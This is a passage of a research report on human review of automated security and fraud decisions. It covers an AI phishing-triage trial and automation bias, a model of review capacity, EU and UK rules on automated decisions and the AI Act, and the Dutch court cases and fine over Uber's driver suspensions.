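| Not malicious, wrong (seeded false negative) | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group and was not significantly more likely to uphold a false positive. However, each participant saw only one seeded false positive. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, showing the verdict could have changed the rate of upholding false positives by anywhere from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase. More importantly for senders of harmless email, both groups upheld about half of the false positives. That makes the review a weak safeguard, even if the analysts reached their conclusions independently.

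The AI's false negatives had a much clearer effect. When the AI marked malicious emails as safe, analysts who saw its verdicts missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group. This strongly suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The payment rules may explain part of both results. Participants earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for a harmless one, because missed attacks cost companies more. Under this scoring, calling an email malicious earns more points on average whenever the chance that it is malicious exceeds 20%. If the AI's "malicious" verdicts are right 80% of the time, an analyst needs strong contrary evidence to disagree with one. If its "not malicious" verdicts are right 95% of the time, agreeing is again the sensible starting point. Speed also affected the payment, which ranged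 from $35 to $85 for people who completed the task in good faith. Some of what looks like carelessness may therefore have been a reasonable response to the incentives. Security teams that fear a missed attack more than a false alarm face similar incentives.

The seeded false positives were probably hard cases too. The control group called 48% of them malicious, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails, without seeing an AI verdict on either. Bono made only five such emails, and a different five might have produced quite different figures. The analysis also left out 13 responses that scored below 40%, but Bono reports that this did not change the findings qualitatively.

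Overall, the AI's verdicts helped the senders of harmless emails. Going by the percentages, an analyst in the control group called about seven of the 20 harmless emails in a queue malicious, compared with about three for an analyst in the aware group. Both caught about four of the five malicious emails. Most of the benefit came when the AI correctly judged an email harmless and this kept an analyst from wrongly calling it malicious.

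In the trial's best-known result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to a rule that closes every email the AI considers harmless without showing it to anyone. Participants in the trial did review those emails, and Bono calculated the effect of the rule afterwards. The rule is meant to free analysts for other work, since they tend to agree with harmless verdicts anyway, but the control group caught 83% of the malicious emails on which the AI was supposedly wrong. A company could instead hide the verdict until the analyst has judged the email, which would take longer and, going by the control group, produce more false alarms.

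The rule also depends on how many attacks the AI misses. Ndichu and colleagues write that filters in production typically suppress less than 2% of real threats. The trial's queues simulated an agent that misses one malicious email in five, a rate Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Under the rule, no analyst would see the missed emails.

Another option is to show reviewers the evidence and leave the verdict out. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that selects relevant data about an alert and displays the evidence for and against each type of attack. The tool improved participants' accuracy by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%. The study had only 13 participants, none of them security analysts, so the idea needs testing on professionals.

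The units in Bono's timing table look inconsistent. Its headings give seconds per email, with 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the full set in the aware group. But an average over all emails cannot be higher than the averages for both kinds, and nobody can open a folder and study an email in two seconds. The numbers are consistent if the first two are minutes per email and the last is minutes per queue, since five emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 at 1.8 minutes take 50 minutes. If so, analysts still upheld half of the false positives after spending about two minutes on each email, compared with the 46 seconds that reviewers have in the account example.

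### A model of review capacity

A team that cannot review every flag has to decide how many to review. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, offer a simple model of that choice. It uses five quantities:

- *P<sub>D</sub>* is the share of attacks that the software flags.
- *P<sub>F</sub>* is the share of harmless events that it flags.
- *p* is the share of flags that a person reviews.
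- *d<sub>H</sub>* is the share of real attacks that a reviewer upholds.
- *f<sub>H</sub>* is the share of false alarms that a reviewer upholds.

The final rates are then:

final detection = *P<sub>D</sub>* × [*p* × *d<sub>H</sub>* + (1 − *p*)]

final false alarms = *P<sub>F</sub>* × [*p* × *f<sub>H</sub>* + (1 − *p*)]

The first term in each bracket covers flags that a person reviews and upholds. The second covers unreviewed flags, on the assumption that the software acts on all of them.

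Aljumaily and colleagues simulate a system that flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. They assume that reviewers uphold 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. Recomputing their results from the equations gives the following:

| Share of flags reviewed | Final detection | Final false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.143 |
| 12% | 0.972 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
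| All | 0.885 | 0.007 |

These match the published figures except for a rounding difference at 12%, where the paper has 0.971. Going from 12% to full review cuts false alarms from 0.126 to 0.007, a factor of about 18. The paper's "roughly 20-fold" reduction holds only when full review is compared with no review.

Detection falls because a reviewer in this model can cancel a flag but cannot create one. Cancelling a false alarm helps a harmless person, but cancelling a correct flag lets an attacker through. If reviewers cancel 10% of correct flags, they lose 10% of the attacks that the software had caught.

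In the account example, the software flagged 95 intruders and 999 harmless people. If reviewers with the assumed accuracy checked every flag, they would leave about 86 intruders and 50 harmless people blocked. They would unblock 949 harmless people and nine or ten intruders, or roughly 100 harmless people for each intruder. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an intruder can do with an account and how much a lockout harms the account's owner.

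### Testing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers uphold only 5% of false alarms. The table below shows the account example under full review, using accuracy figures from different sources.

| Source of the accuracy figures | Real threats upheld | False alarms upheld | Intruders still blocked (of 95) | Harmless people still blocked (of 999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
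| Aljumaily and colleagues, assumed | 90% | 5% | 86 | 50 |
| Moosmann and colleagues, measured | 79% | 10% | 75 | 104 |
| Bono, aware group, measured | 88% | 54% | 84 | 539 |

The measured rows are only illustrations, because judging emails or network alarms differs from judging accounts. They still show how much the outcome depends on the quality of the review. With the figures from Bono's trial, more than half of the wrongly blocked people would stay blocked even if a person reviewed every case.

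The model also assumes that accuracy stays constant however many flags each person handles. The laboratory experiments on rare threats are evidence against this assumption, and Aljumaily and colleagues list the omission of fatigue among the model's limits. The assumption matters because the two reviewers would have only 46 seconds per flag if they examined all 1,094. At five minutes per flag, they would reach 168. If they then achieved the model's assumed accuracy, they would restore access to about 146 harmless people and one or two intruders, and 853 harmless people would remain locked out.

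The two equations in Aljumaily and colleagues' model do not support their claim that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Each additional reviewed flag has the same expected benefit and the same expected cost, so if reviewing one flag is worthwhile, reviewing all of them is too. Reviewing only some flags could be best if reviewers became less accurate as they sped up, or if they started with the most doubtful flags, but the model includes neither effect. It selects flags for review at random, and Aljumaily and colleagues expect that choosing them by priority would generally give better results.

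The most important assumption is that the software acts on every flag that nobody reviews. This describes a system that blocks first and lets people reverse the block. If a person must approve each block before it takes effect, unreviewed flags lead to no action, and the equations become:

final detection = *P<sub>D</sub>* × *p* × *d<sub>H</sub>*

final false alarms = *P<sub>F</sub>* × *p* × *f<sub>H</sub>*

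When the software only flags people and a reviewer must decide to block them, more review catches more intruders. With time for 168 of the 1,094 flags, the two reviewers would block about 13 intruders and 8 harmless people. If the software instead blocked everyone it flagged until a reviewer cleared them, the same reviewers would leave about 94 intruders and 853 harmless people blocked. The default for unreviewed flags therefore affects far more people than the reviewers do. The two defaults lead to the same result only when the team can review every flag.

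Automatic action can also fail, for example if an attacker keeps a second way into the account or the block does not reach every system. Aljumaily and colleagues accept that such failures would strengthen the case for human review. If reviewers repair enough failed blocks, they could stop more attacks than they release, and review would also improve detection.

The model has no empirical validation, and its figures for the detectors' accuracy are illustrative. Its main mechanism is still sound for a system that blocks people before human review, where a reviewer of flags can contribute by releasing those flagged by mistake.

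### Who benefits from review

Human review mainly protects people who are wrongly flagged, provided that the reviewer can tell their cases from real threats. It also weakens detection when a reviewer clears a real intruder, which hurts the organisation and anyone the intruder goes on to harm.

The case for human review depends on how accurate the software is. At 99% precision, the software in the account example would flag 95 intruders and one harmless person. If reviewers were as accurate as Aljumaily and colleagues assume, reviewing all 96 flags would release that person but also nine or ten intruders. A security team could reasonably skip this review and give anyone wrongly flagged a quick way to object instead. The case for review is much stronger when 999 of 1,094 flags are wrong, but reviewers then have less time for each person.

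A security team is held responsible for any intruders its reviewers release, so it has little reason of its own to accept that risk. The amount of review that wrongly flagged people get may therefore depend on whether someone outside the team can require it.

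## Legal rules on human involvement and the security tools they leave out

Regulators and courts in the European Union can require human review under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation that uses one of the three exceptions must usually offer human intervention to anyone who asks for it.

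A bank can therefore comply in two ways. An analyst can genuinely decide whether to block an account, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or the software can decide alone under one of the exceptions. If its analysts only click "approve", the bank needs an exception, even though it may believe that Article 22 does not apply.

### What Article 22 covers

The word "decision" is broad. Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the GDPR's binding articles, says that a decision "may include a measure". A payment hold can therefore count even if the bank calls it a temporary precaution. But the decision must concern a person, because the GDPR protects only human beings. Locking an employee out of a work account is a decision about a person, but blocking a rented server usually isn't.

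The effect on the person must also be serious. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators give cancelling a contract and denying a social benefit as examples of legal effects. Under the guidelines, other effects count as similarly significant if, for instance, they considerably change someone's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or exclude the person from something important.

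Quarantining a newsletter or locking an account for five minutes will normally fall below this threshold, while an account suspension that costs a driver a week's income is probably above it. Payment holds are harder to classify because the same hold can delay a video game purchase or a tenant's rent, and the software usually can't distinguish between them. Slow review can also make a block significant, for example when one meant to last ten minutes stays in place all weekend because nobody has reviewed it.

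### The three exceptions and recital 71

The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. A bank can argue that it cannot run an account safely without stopping suspicious payments within seconds. The regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so the exception fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. However, they accept that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. An organisation cannot use the exception if it has no contract with the person, such as a shop whose cameras match a passer-by to a watchlist.

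The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also protects the person's rights. Recital 71's examples of what such a law may authorise include monitoring for fraud and tax evasion, and ensuring the security and reliability of a service.

A recital can only help to interpret the binding text, so this one does not give security software general permission. The organisation still has to point to an actual law. EU payment rules, for example, require banks to have systems that detect fraudulent transactions. That duty does not clearly authorise software to close a customer's account without human involvement, and a bank that relied on it would also have to show where the law sets out the customer's safeguards.

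Explicit consent is the third exception and probably the least useful for security. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a customer cannot open an account without it or an employee fears the consequences of refusing. People can also withdraw consent, and an intruder would have good reason to do so.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the decision, which matters for the right to reasons and appeal.

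The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. A company that locks people out because their face or typing rhythm does not match its records may therefore be unable to rely on its contract with them to justify the decision.

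### When a person's involvement counts

The regulators' guidelines require human oversight of a decision to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

According to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether information beyond the algorithm's data is relevant. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has merely misplaced a comma. In another, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment.

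By this standard, an analyst who sees only "0.87, unusual sign-in" is in a weak position, even with full authority to unlock the account. But the AP warns that gathering more information can itself affect the person, and data protection law limits how much an organisation may collect. A security team that searched an employee's private messages to check a doubtful alert could do more harm than the alert did.

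The AP also expects reviewers to consider the affected person's interests. It gives the example of an insurance intermediary that undermines this by telling its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favor too often. A fraud team required to uphold a target share of blocks would have the same problem.

The law is still unsettled. The AP acknowledges that nobody has fully defined meaningful intervention, and it quotes researchers who found few court precedents. Its draft is expressly a design tool, not a checklist, so a company that followed every suggestion could still lose in court. No rule sets a minimum review time or number of overrides. Dutch courts have had to judge Uber's account of its own review in cases over its fraud suspensions.

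Article 22 concerns "a decision", so a proper review of one person's case does not cover anyone else's. If the software in the account example blocked everyone it flagged and two reviewers reached 168 of them in a day, the other 926 people would face solely automated decisions. A weekly audit might improve the next week's rules, but those 926 decisions would still be solely automated.

The same reasoning applies when software suspends accounts at once and an analyst checks them later. In Baum and Laux's terms, the analyst is a switch and cannot make the original suspension a human decision. If the suspension is significant from the start, the organisation needs an exception. It also needs one if its analysts approve every suspension without looking, because their approval is a token gesture. Once an exception applies, the later review can serve as a safeguard.

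### SCHUFA and the vendor's risk score

Many organisations buy their risk scores from someone else, so it can be unclear who makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU settled this question for credit scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA gave the score and a general description of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

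The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not get an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, or from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not object.

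Suppose a vendor gives online marketplaces a fraud score for each seller, and one marketplace has a clerk close every account that scores above 0.8 without checking anything else. The marketplace has a problem under the token-gesture rule. After SCHUFA, the vendor may have one too, because its score effectively determined whether the seller kept the contract.

The vendor would then need its own exception, which could be hard to get because it has no contract with the seller and has probably never asked for consent. It also may not know how heavily each client relies on the score, since one might close accounts automatically while another uses the score only to decide which cases to investigate. A cautious vendor could require its clients to examine other evidence before acting and check that they do.

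It remains unclear how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement with the score would not settle the question, for the same reason that a low override rate does not prove that review is only formal. Better evidence would be whether the analysts look at other information, and what they do when it conflicts with the score.

The judgment has other limits for security tools. It concerns a credit agency that decided for itself how to use personal data. A vendor that only runs software on a client's instructions is usually a "processor", and the client is then more likely to be responsible for the decision. The Court also worded its ruling in terms of contracts, so it fits a closed bank account better than a police search. The Court's concern about a gap in protection would apply to other decisions too, but it did not rule on them.

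### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how a system is designed, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR regulates individual decisions. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must build them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

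This comes close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But apart from a special rule for biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to review a particular case. A company could provide a good interface, a stop button and trained staff, and still let the software make every decision. It would then comply with Article 14 but still need an exception under Article 22.

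The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission wanted technical standards to be ready first. The amendment was adopted on 29 June and took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

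### Which security tools escape it

These duties will not apply to most security software even after 2027. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not include network defence or payment fraud detection. The Act also excludes some security tools that might otherwise fall into a listed category.

| Tool | Is it high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detector at a power company | Generally no | Under recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity are not "safety components" of critical infrastructure |
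| Bank's payment fraud model | Generally no | Annex III, point 5, exempts the detection of financial fraud from the category for credit scoring |
| Face check that confirms an account holder's identity | Generally no | The biometrics category excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity |
| Tool that scores employees as possible insider threats | Probably | Point 4 covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour |
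| Model that helps an authority decide whether to stop someone's benefits | Probably | Point 5 covers decisions to grant, reduce or revoke public benefits |
| Camera system that matches passers-by to a watchlist | Generally yes, if lawful at all | Point 1 covers remote biometric identification |

The 2026 amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to the Society for Computers & Law, AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically make a product high-risk if their failure does not endanger health or safety. The society's list of agreed changes includes none to the cybersecurity or fraud exclusions.

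Both exclusions depend on what the tool is for. Recital 55 excludes components used "solely" for cybersecurity, so a provider cannot rely on it for software that both detects intruders and decides when to shut a gas valve. The fraud exemption applies only within the credit-scoring category. It does not exempt a tool that falls into another category, such as one that a bank uses to evaluate its own staff for signs of fraud.

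Staff monitoring is the most likely way for an ordinary security team to come under the Act. Software that detects a stolen password is probably outside point 4, since its purpose is to find an intruder. A product that gives every employee a daily risk score based on their working hours, downloads and messages looks much more like monitoring and evaluating behaviour. Many tools do both, and the provider's description of the intended purpose will matter a lot. The Act lets providers argue that some listed systems pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

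The Act also applies only to AI systems, so a rule written by a person will normally fall outside it. Article 22 makes no such distinction, so closing someone's account under a simple rule can be a solely automated decision.

Under these exclusions, a bank's fraud model can block someone's money without meeting the AI Act's oversight standard. One argument for the exclusions is that a lengthy compliance process could delay defences against attackers who change their methods every week. But the exclusions depend on a tool's purpose, not on how much harm its mistakes do. Article 22 remains the main protection in those cases, and it applies only when the effect on the person is serious enough.

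### Account suspensions under other laws

Other laws treat the same suspension quite differently. Suppose software suspends a delivery rider's account for suspected fraud, and no person is involved.

| Law | May the software suspend the account alone? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception, if the effect is significant |
| EU Platform Work Directive | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Generally yes, with safeguards |
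| California's automated decision-making rules | Generally yes, with notice and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person |

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, including the self-employed. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This rule has no exception for fraud, consent or contractual necessity. A platform that wants to act within seconds would have to use a measure that leaves the account open, such as holding one suspicious payment. Even that could be unlawful if it harmed the worker as much as a suspension would.

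To give reviewers some independence, the directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, to give those staff the authority to override automated decisions, and not to dismiss or punish them for doing so. These rules address a problem that the EDPS found in Polish job centres, where some managers discouraged overrides. The directive does not specify how much thought a human must give a decision in order to "take" it. A platform that employs people to click "suspend" could claim to comply, and a court would probably have to look at how those people work, as it would under Article 22.

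Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A rider in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, because directives bind states. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since February 2026, new rules under its 2025 Act have replaced the UK version of Article 22 and kept the general restriction mainly for sensitive data. Organisations may otherwise take significant decisions by software alone if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision falls outside these rules only if human involvement in it is "meaningful", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations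 about what counts as meaningful.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and the UK Act added a new one for "recognised legitimate interests", including detecting and preventing crime. An organisation that uses this basis does not have to weigh its interests against those of the person, but it cannot use it for a significant decision that software takes alone. A retailer that automatically bans suspected fraudsters would therefore need another basis, usually the ordinary "legitimate interests" one, which requires that weighing.

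California's rules define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An analyst who has the authority but looks only at the score would fail the second requirement. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

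The rules cover only certain decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to suspending a worker, but generally not to closing someone's email or social media account. They also don't cover many decisions by banks, because California's privacy law exempts data that the federal law on financial privacy already covers. People can opt out of automated decisions unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. That exception suits security better than the opt-out, which would let a suspected fraudster avoid the fraud check.

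### The proposal to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals*, 2025). The postponement of the AI Act's duties came from the same package, but the GDPR changes are in a separate bill that has not become law.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban. Logically, the change is smaller than AK Europa suggests, because the same three exceptions would apply and decisions outside them would remain unlawful. Removing the word "right" might still influence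 judges, and would make it harder for people to see that the rule gives them a right.

The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For example, if a bank could afford enough analysts to check every suspicious payment before blocking it, that would count against the bank on the regulators' narrow reading of "necessary". Under the proposal it would not, although the bank would still have to show that the contract required the decision itself.

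Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first removed the change in the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion of both the new Article 22 and its explanatory recital in its *Assessment of the first draft*, and urged the governments not to reopen the matter.

The governments reopened the matter within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April on the second draft, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the language of rights. It also restores recital 38, with the clarification that a contract decision need not be one that only software could take. The compromise therefore keeps much of the practical effect of the Commission's new structure, although the governments had rejected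 the structure itself.

This compromise was still in the Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The draft contains the same recital and keeps the three safeguards, so a customer could still demand human intervention. Any corresponding changes for police and criminal justice authorities, which have their own data protection directive, would come later.

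The June draft would also create a new ground for using biometric data to verify someone's identity, but would not add it to the short list of grounds that permit solely automated decisions based on sensitive data. A company could therefore be allowed to run a face check under the new ground, but not to lock someone out without human involvement because the check failed.

The governments agreed their final negotiating position in October 2026. Neither *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) nor *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) lists Article 22 among the position's main GDPR changes. The June compromise may have survived and attracted little attention, or the governments may have dropped it again, so the June draft is only a provisional guide to their position on Article 22.

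If recital 38 becomes law, companies will have less reason to check contract decisions before they take effect, and more of the review will happen after someone complains. Checking all 1,094 flags in the account example at five minutes each takes about 91 hours. If only 200 of the people affected asked for a review, the work would take about 17 hours. The other 894 would get no review, and at the example's error rate most of them would have done nothing wrong.

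When White reported on the governments' agreement, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. Once it does, the two sides must negotiate a common text. Until they agree one, the existing Article 22 applies, along with regulators' narrow reading of when a contract makes an automated decision necessary.

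## How a claimed human review was tested: the Uber fraud suspensions

In October 2020, four Uber drivers, three British and one Portuguese, sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber had closed their accounts for fraud, and they argued that its software had closed them alone, in breach of Article 22. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. The Next Web (2020) quoted its statement to the BBC that the drivers lost their accounts only after "manual reviews by our specialist team". Two Dutch courts later reached opposite conclusions about that review. In August 2026 the AP, the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber €824.99 million over other automated decisions about drivers, including temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

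### From fraud signal to closed account

In *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, van Helden (2021) reports that Uber accused the drivers of two kinds of fraud: posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and manipulating the driver app to identify the more expensive rides before accepting them. Software can easily get the first kind wrong. A driver and a flatmate who books rides from the same address might look like one person in the data, and a phone call could show that they are two.

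BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the process that Uber said it followed. A program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and sent a signal to Uber's operational risk team in Kraków. Under internal protocols, the team's employees had to consider other facts and circumstances besides the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Two employees had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account, a step it calls deactivation.

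This procedure is good in principle, but how much the second employee adds depends on whether the two judge the case independently. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict upheld 54% of its false positives. Two such reviewers working independently would both uphold a false accusation about 29% of the time, but if the second simply followed the first, the figure would still be 54%.

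Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final. Its messages to three of them gave no details of what they had supposedly done. Uber's privacy notice at the time listed the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making. This casts doubt on the claim that people made these decisions, though a general notice can't prove what happened in the four cases.

### Why the first court accepted Uber's account

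The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Uber on this point on 11 March 2021, finding that "meaningful human intervention" had preceded the deactivations. The court had not tested this claim. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the risk team's work. Because the court found no solely automated decision, it also refused to make Uber explain the logic of its software.

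Gellert and colleagues, specialists in this area of law, called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had taken the decisions. The appeal court disagreed two years later. The specialists' reaction shows how convincing a description of a review procedure can be when nobody has seen the files.

According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the judgment, the court did order Uber to give two of the four drivers the personal data behind its decision so that they could check it. Uber had not specified what those two had done wrong.

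According to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*, the organisations supporting the drivers complained that the 2021 rulings "unduly put the burden of proof" on workers. Their complaint had merit, because a driver in London cannot know what two employees did in Kraków. But a driver can still dispute the company's account and ask it for proof.

People often confuse this ruling with another from the same court, published on 14 April 2021, which ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers. *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (Butler, 2021) reported that those drivers also said Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud based on mistaken information from its technology. The order annulled Uber's "automated decisions" about them, as quoted in *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed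 by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). Because Uber took no part in that case, the court ruled by default and did not examine the risk team's work either.

### What the appeal court found missing

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March 2021 finding for three of the four drivers. It first found that the decisions were serious enough for Article 22, because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts and they could no longer earn money through the app. It then found that Uber had not shown that its risk team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

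The court concluded that Uber had failed to show that the reviews were more than a symbolic act. The employees in Kraków may have studied each file carefully, but without evidence that they had, the court treated the decisions as solely automated. Some summaries overstate this conclusion. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, says the court found that the reviews were only a symbolic act.

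BDK Advokati and WageIndicator between them identify four gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about these three drivers.
- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted the three or otherwise let them give their side.
- There were no examples of the risk team contacting a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then using the conversation to decide whether to close the account.
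- There were no figures for how often this happened.

The court wanted to know what Uber's employees had done, but the protocols only described what they were supposed to do. The first two gaps concern the individual drivers, and the other two concern how the team normally worked. A firm would be wise to have both kinds of evidence. If it can prove that reviewers cleared 200 of 1,000 flagged drivers last year, it has good evidence that its review can change outcomes, but it has not shown that anyone read the file of the driver who is suing.

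The most useful evidence in an individual case is a record made at the time. It might include that the software had linked a driver's phone to a passenger's account, that the reviewer checked whether the car had moved during the trips, and that the driver blamed a flatmate when the reviewer called. It should also include the reviewer's reason for accepting or rejecting that explanation. A log of only the reviewers' names and approvals would establish only that two people had approved the deactivation.

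The fourth driver, whom the judgment calls plaintiff 3, lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute that. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber's message to this driver, unlike its messages to the other three, had also described the alleged behaviour.

An interview gives the reviewer information that the software did not have and a chance to change the outcome, but it is not conclusive evidence of a real review, because the interviewer may already have decided. The court may have accepted it so readily because nobody contested it, just as the lower court had accepted Uber's whole account in 2021.

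BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before the decision. That seems to go slightly beyond the court's reasoning, in which the lack of contact was one of several gaps in the evidence. The difference matters for security teams because contacting a suspect can warn an attacker, and an intruder may answer messages sent to a stolen account. A team with good reason not to contact a suspect should record that reason, and will need stronger evidence of what else its reviewers examined.

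### Trade secrets and the €584,000 penalty

Because the court now regarded the three decisions as solely automated, those drivers had a right to meaningful information about how Uber had made them. Metikoš (2023) reports in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the information had to cover the factors in the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", and be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber also had to provide the personal data it had based the decisions on, so that the drivers could check its accuracy.

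Uber objected that disclosing this information would reveal trade secrets, help fraudsters evade its controls and give competitors an advantage. The court held that refusing to disclose anything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since Uber could protect its secrets by disclosing only part of the information. For example, a company might tell a driver that repeated cancellations between the same two accounts counted heavily against them, without saying how many cancellations trigger a flag. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, says the court weighed secrecy against the harm of dismissing and disciplining workers without explanation.

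The driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get this information, because the court limited the right to decisions that were solely automated. Metikoš criticises that limit because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020. Under the Dutch court's approach, a company that can prove its human review was real may have to disclose less about its software.

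Uber did not comply with the order in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. On 5 October 2023 the district court held that it owed them €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day. The sum equals 146 days of non-compliance at that rate.

ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union that backed the case, says Uber had supplied only further information about its human review. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated, and the judge rejected this. More detail about the reviewers might have helped Uber before the appeal judgment, but the order required it to explain the software. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model.

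### The regulator's €825 million fine

The AP's investigation began with a different group of drivers. In 2020 the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The AP took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It announced the fine on 21 August 2026, and its decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022.

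Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). The systems also acted against drivers with low customer ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP classed the deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

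| Reason for the action | Temporary deactivation | Permanent deactivation |
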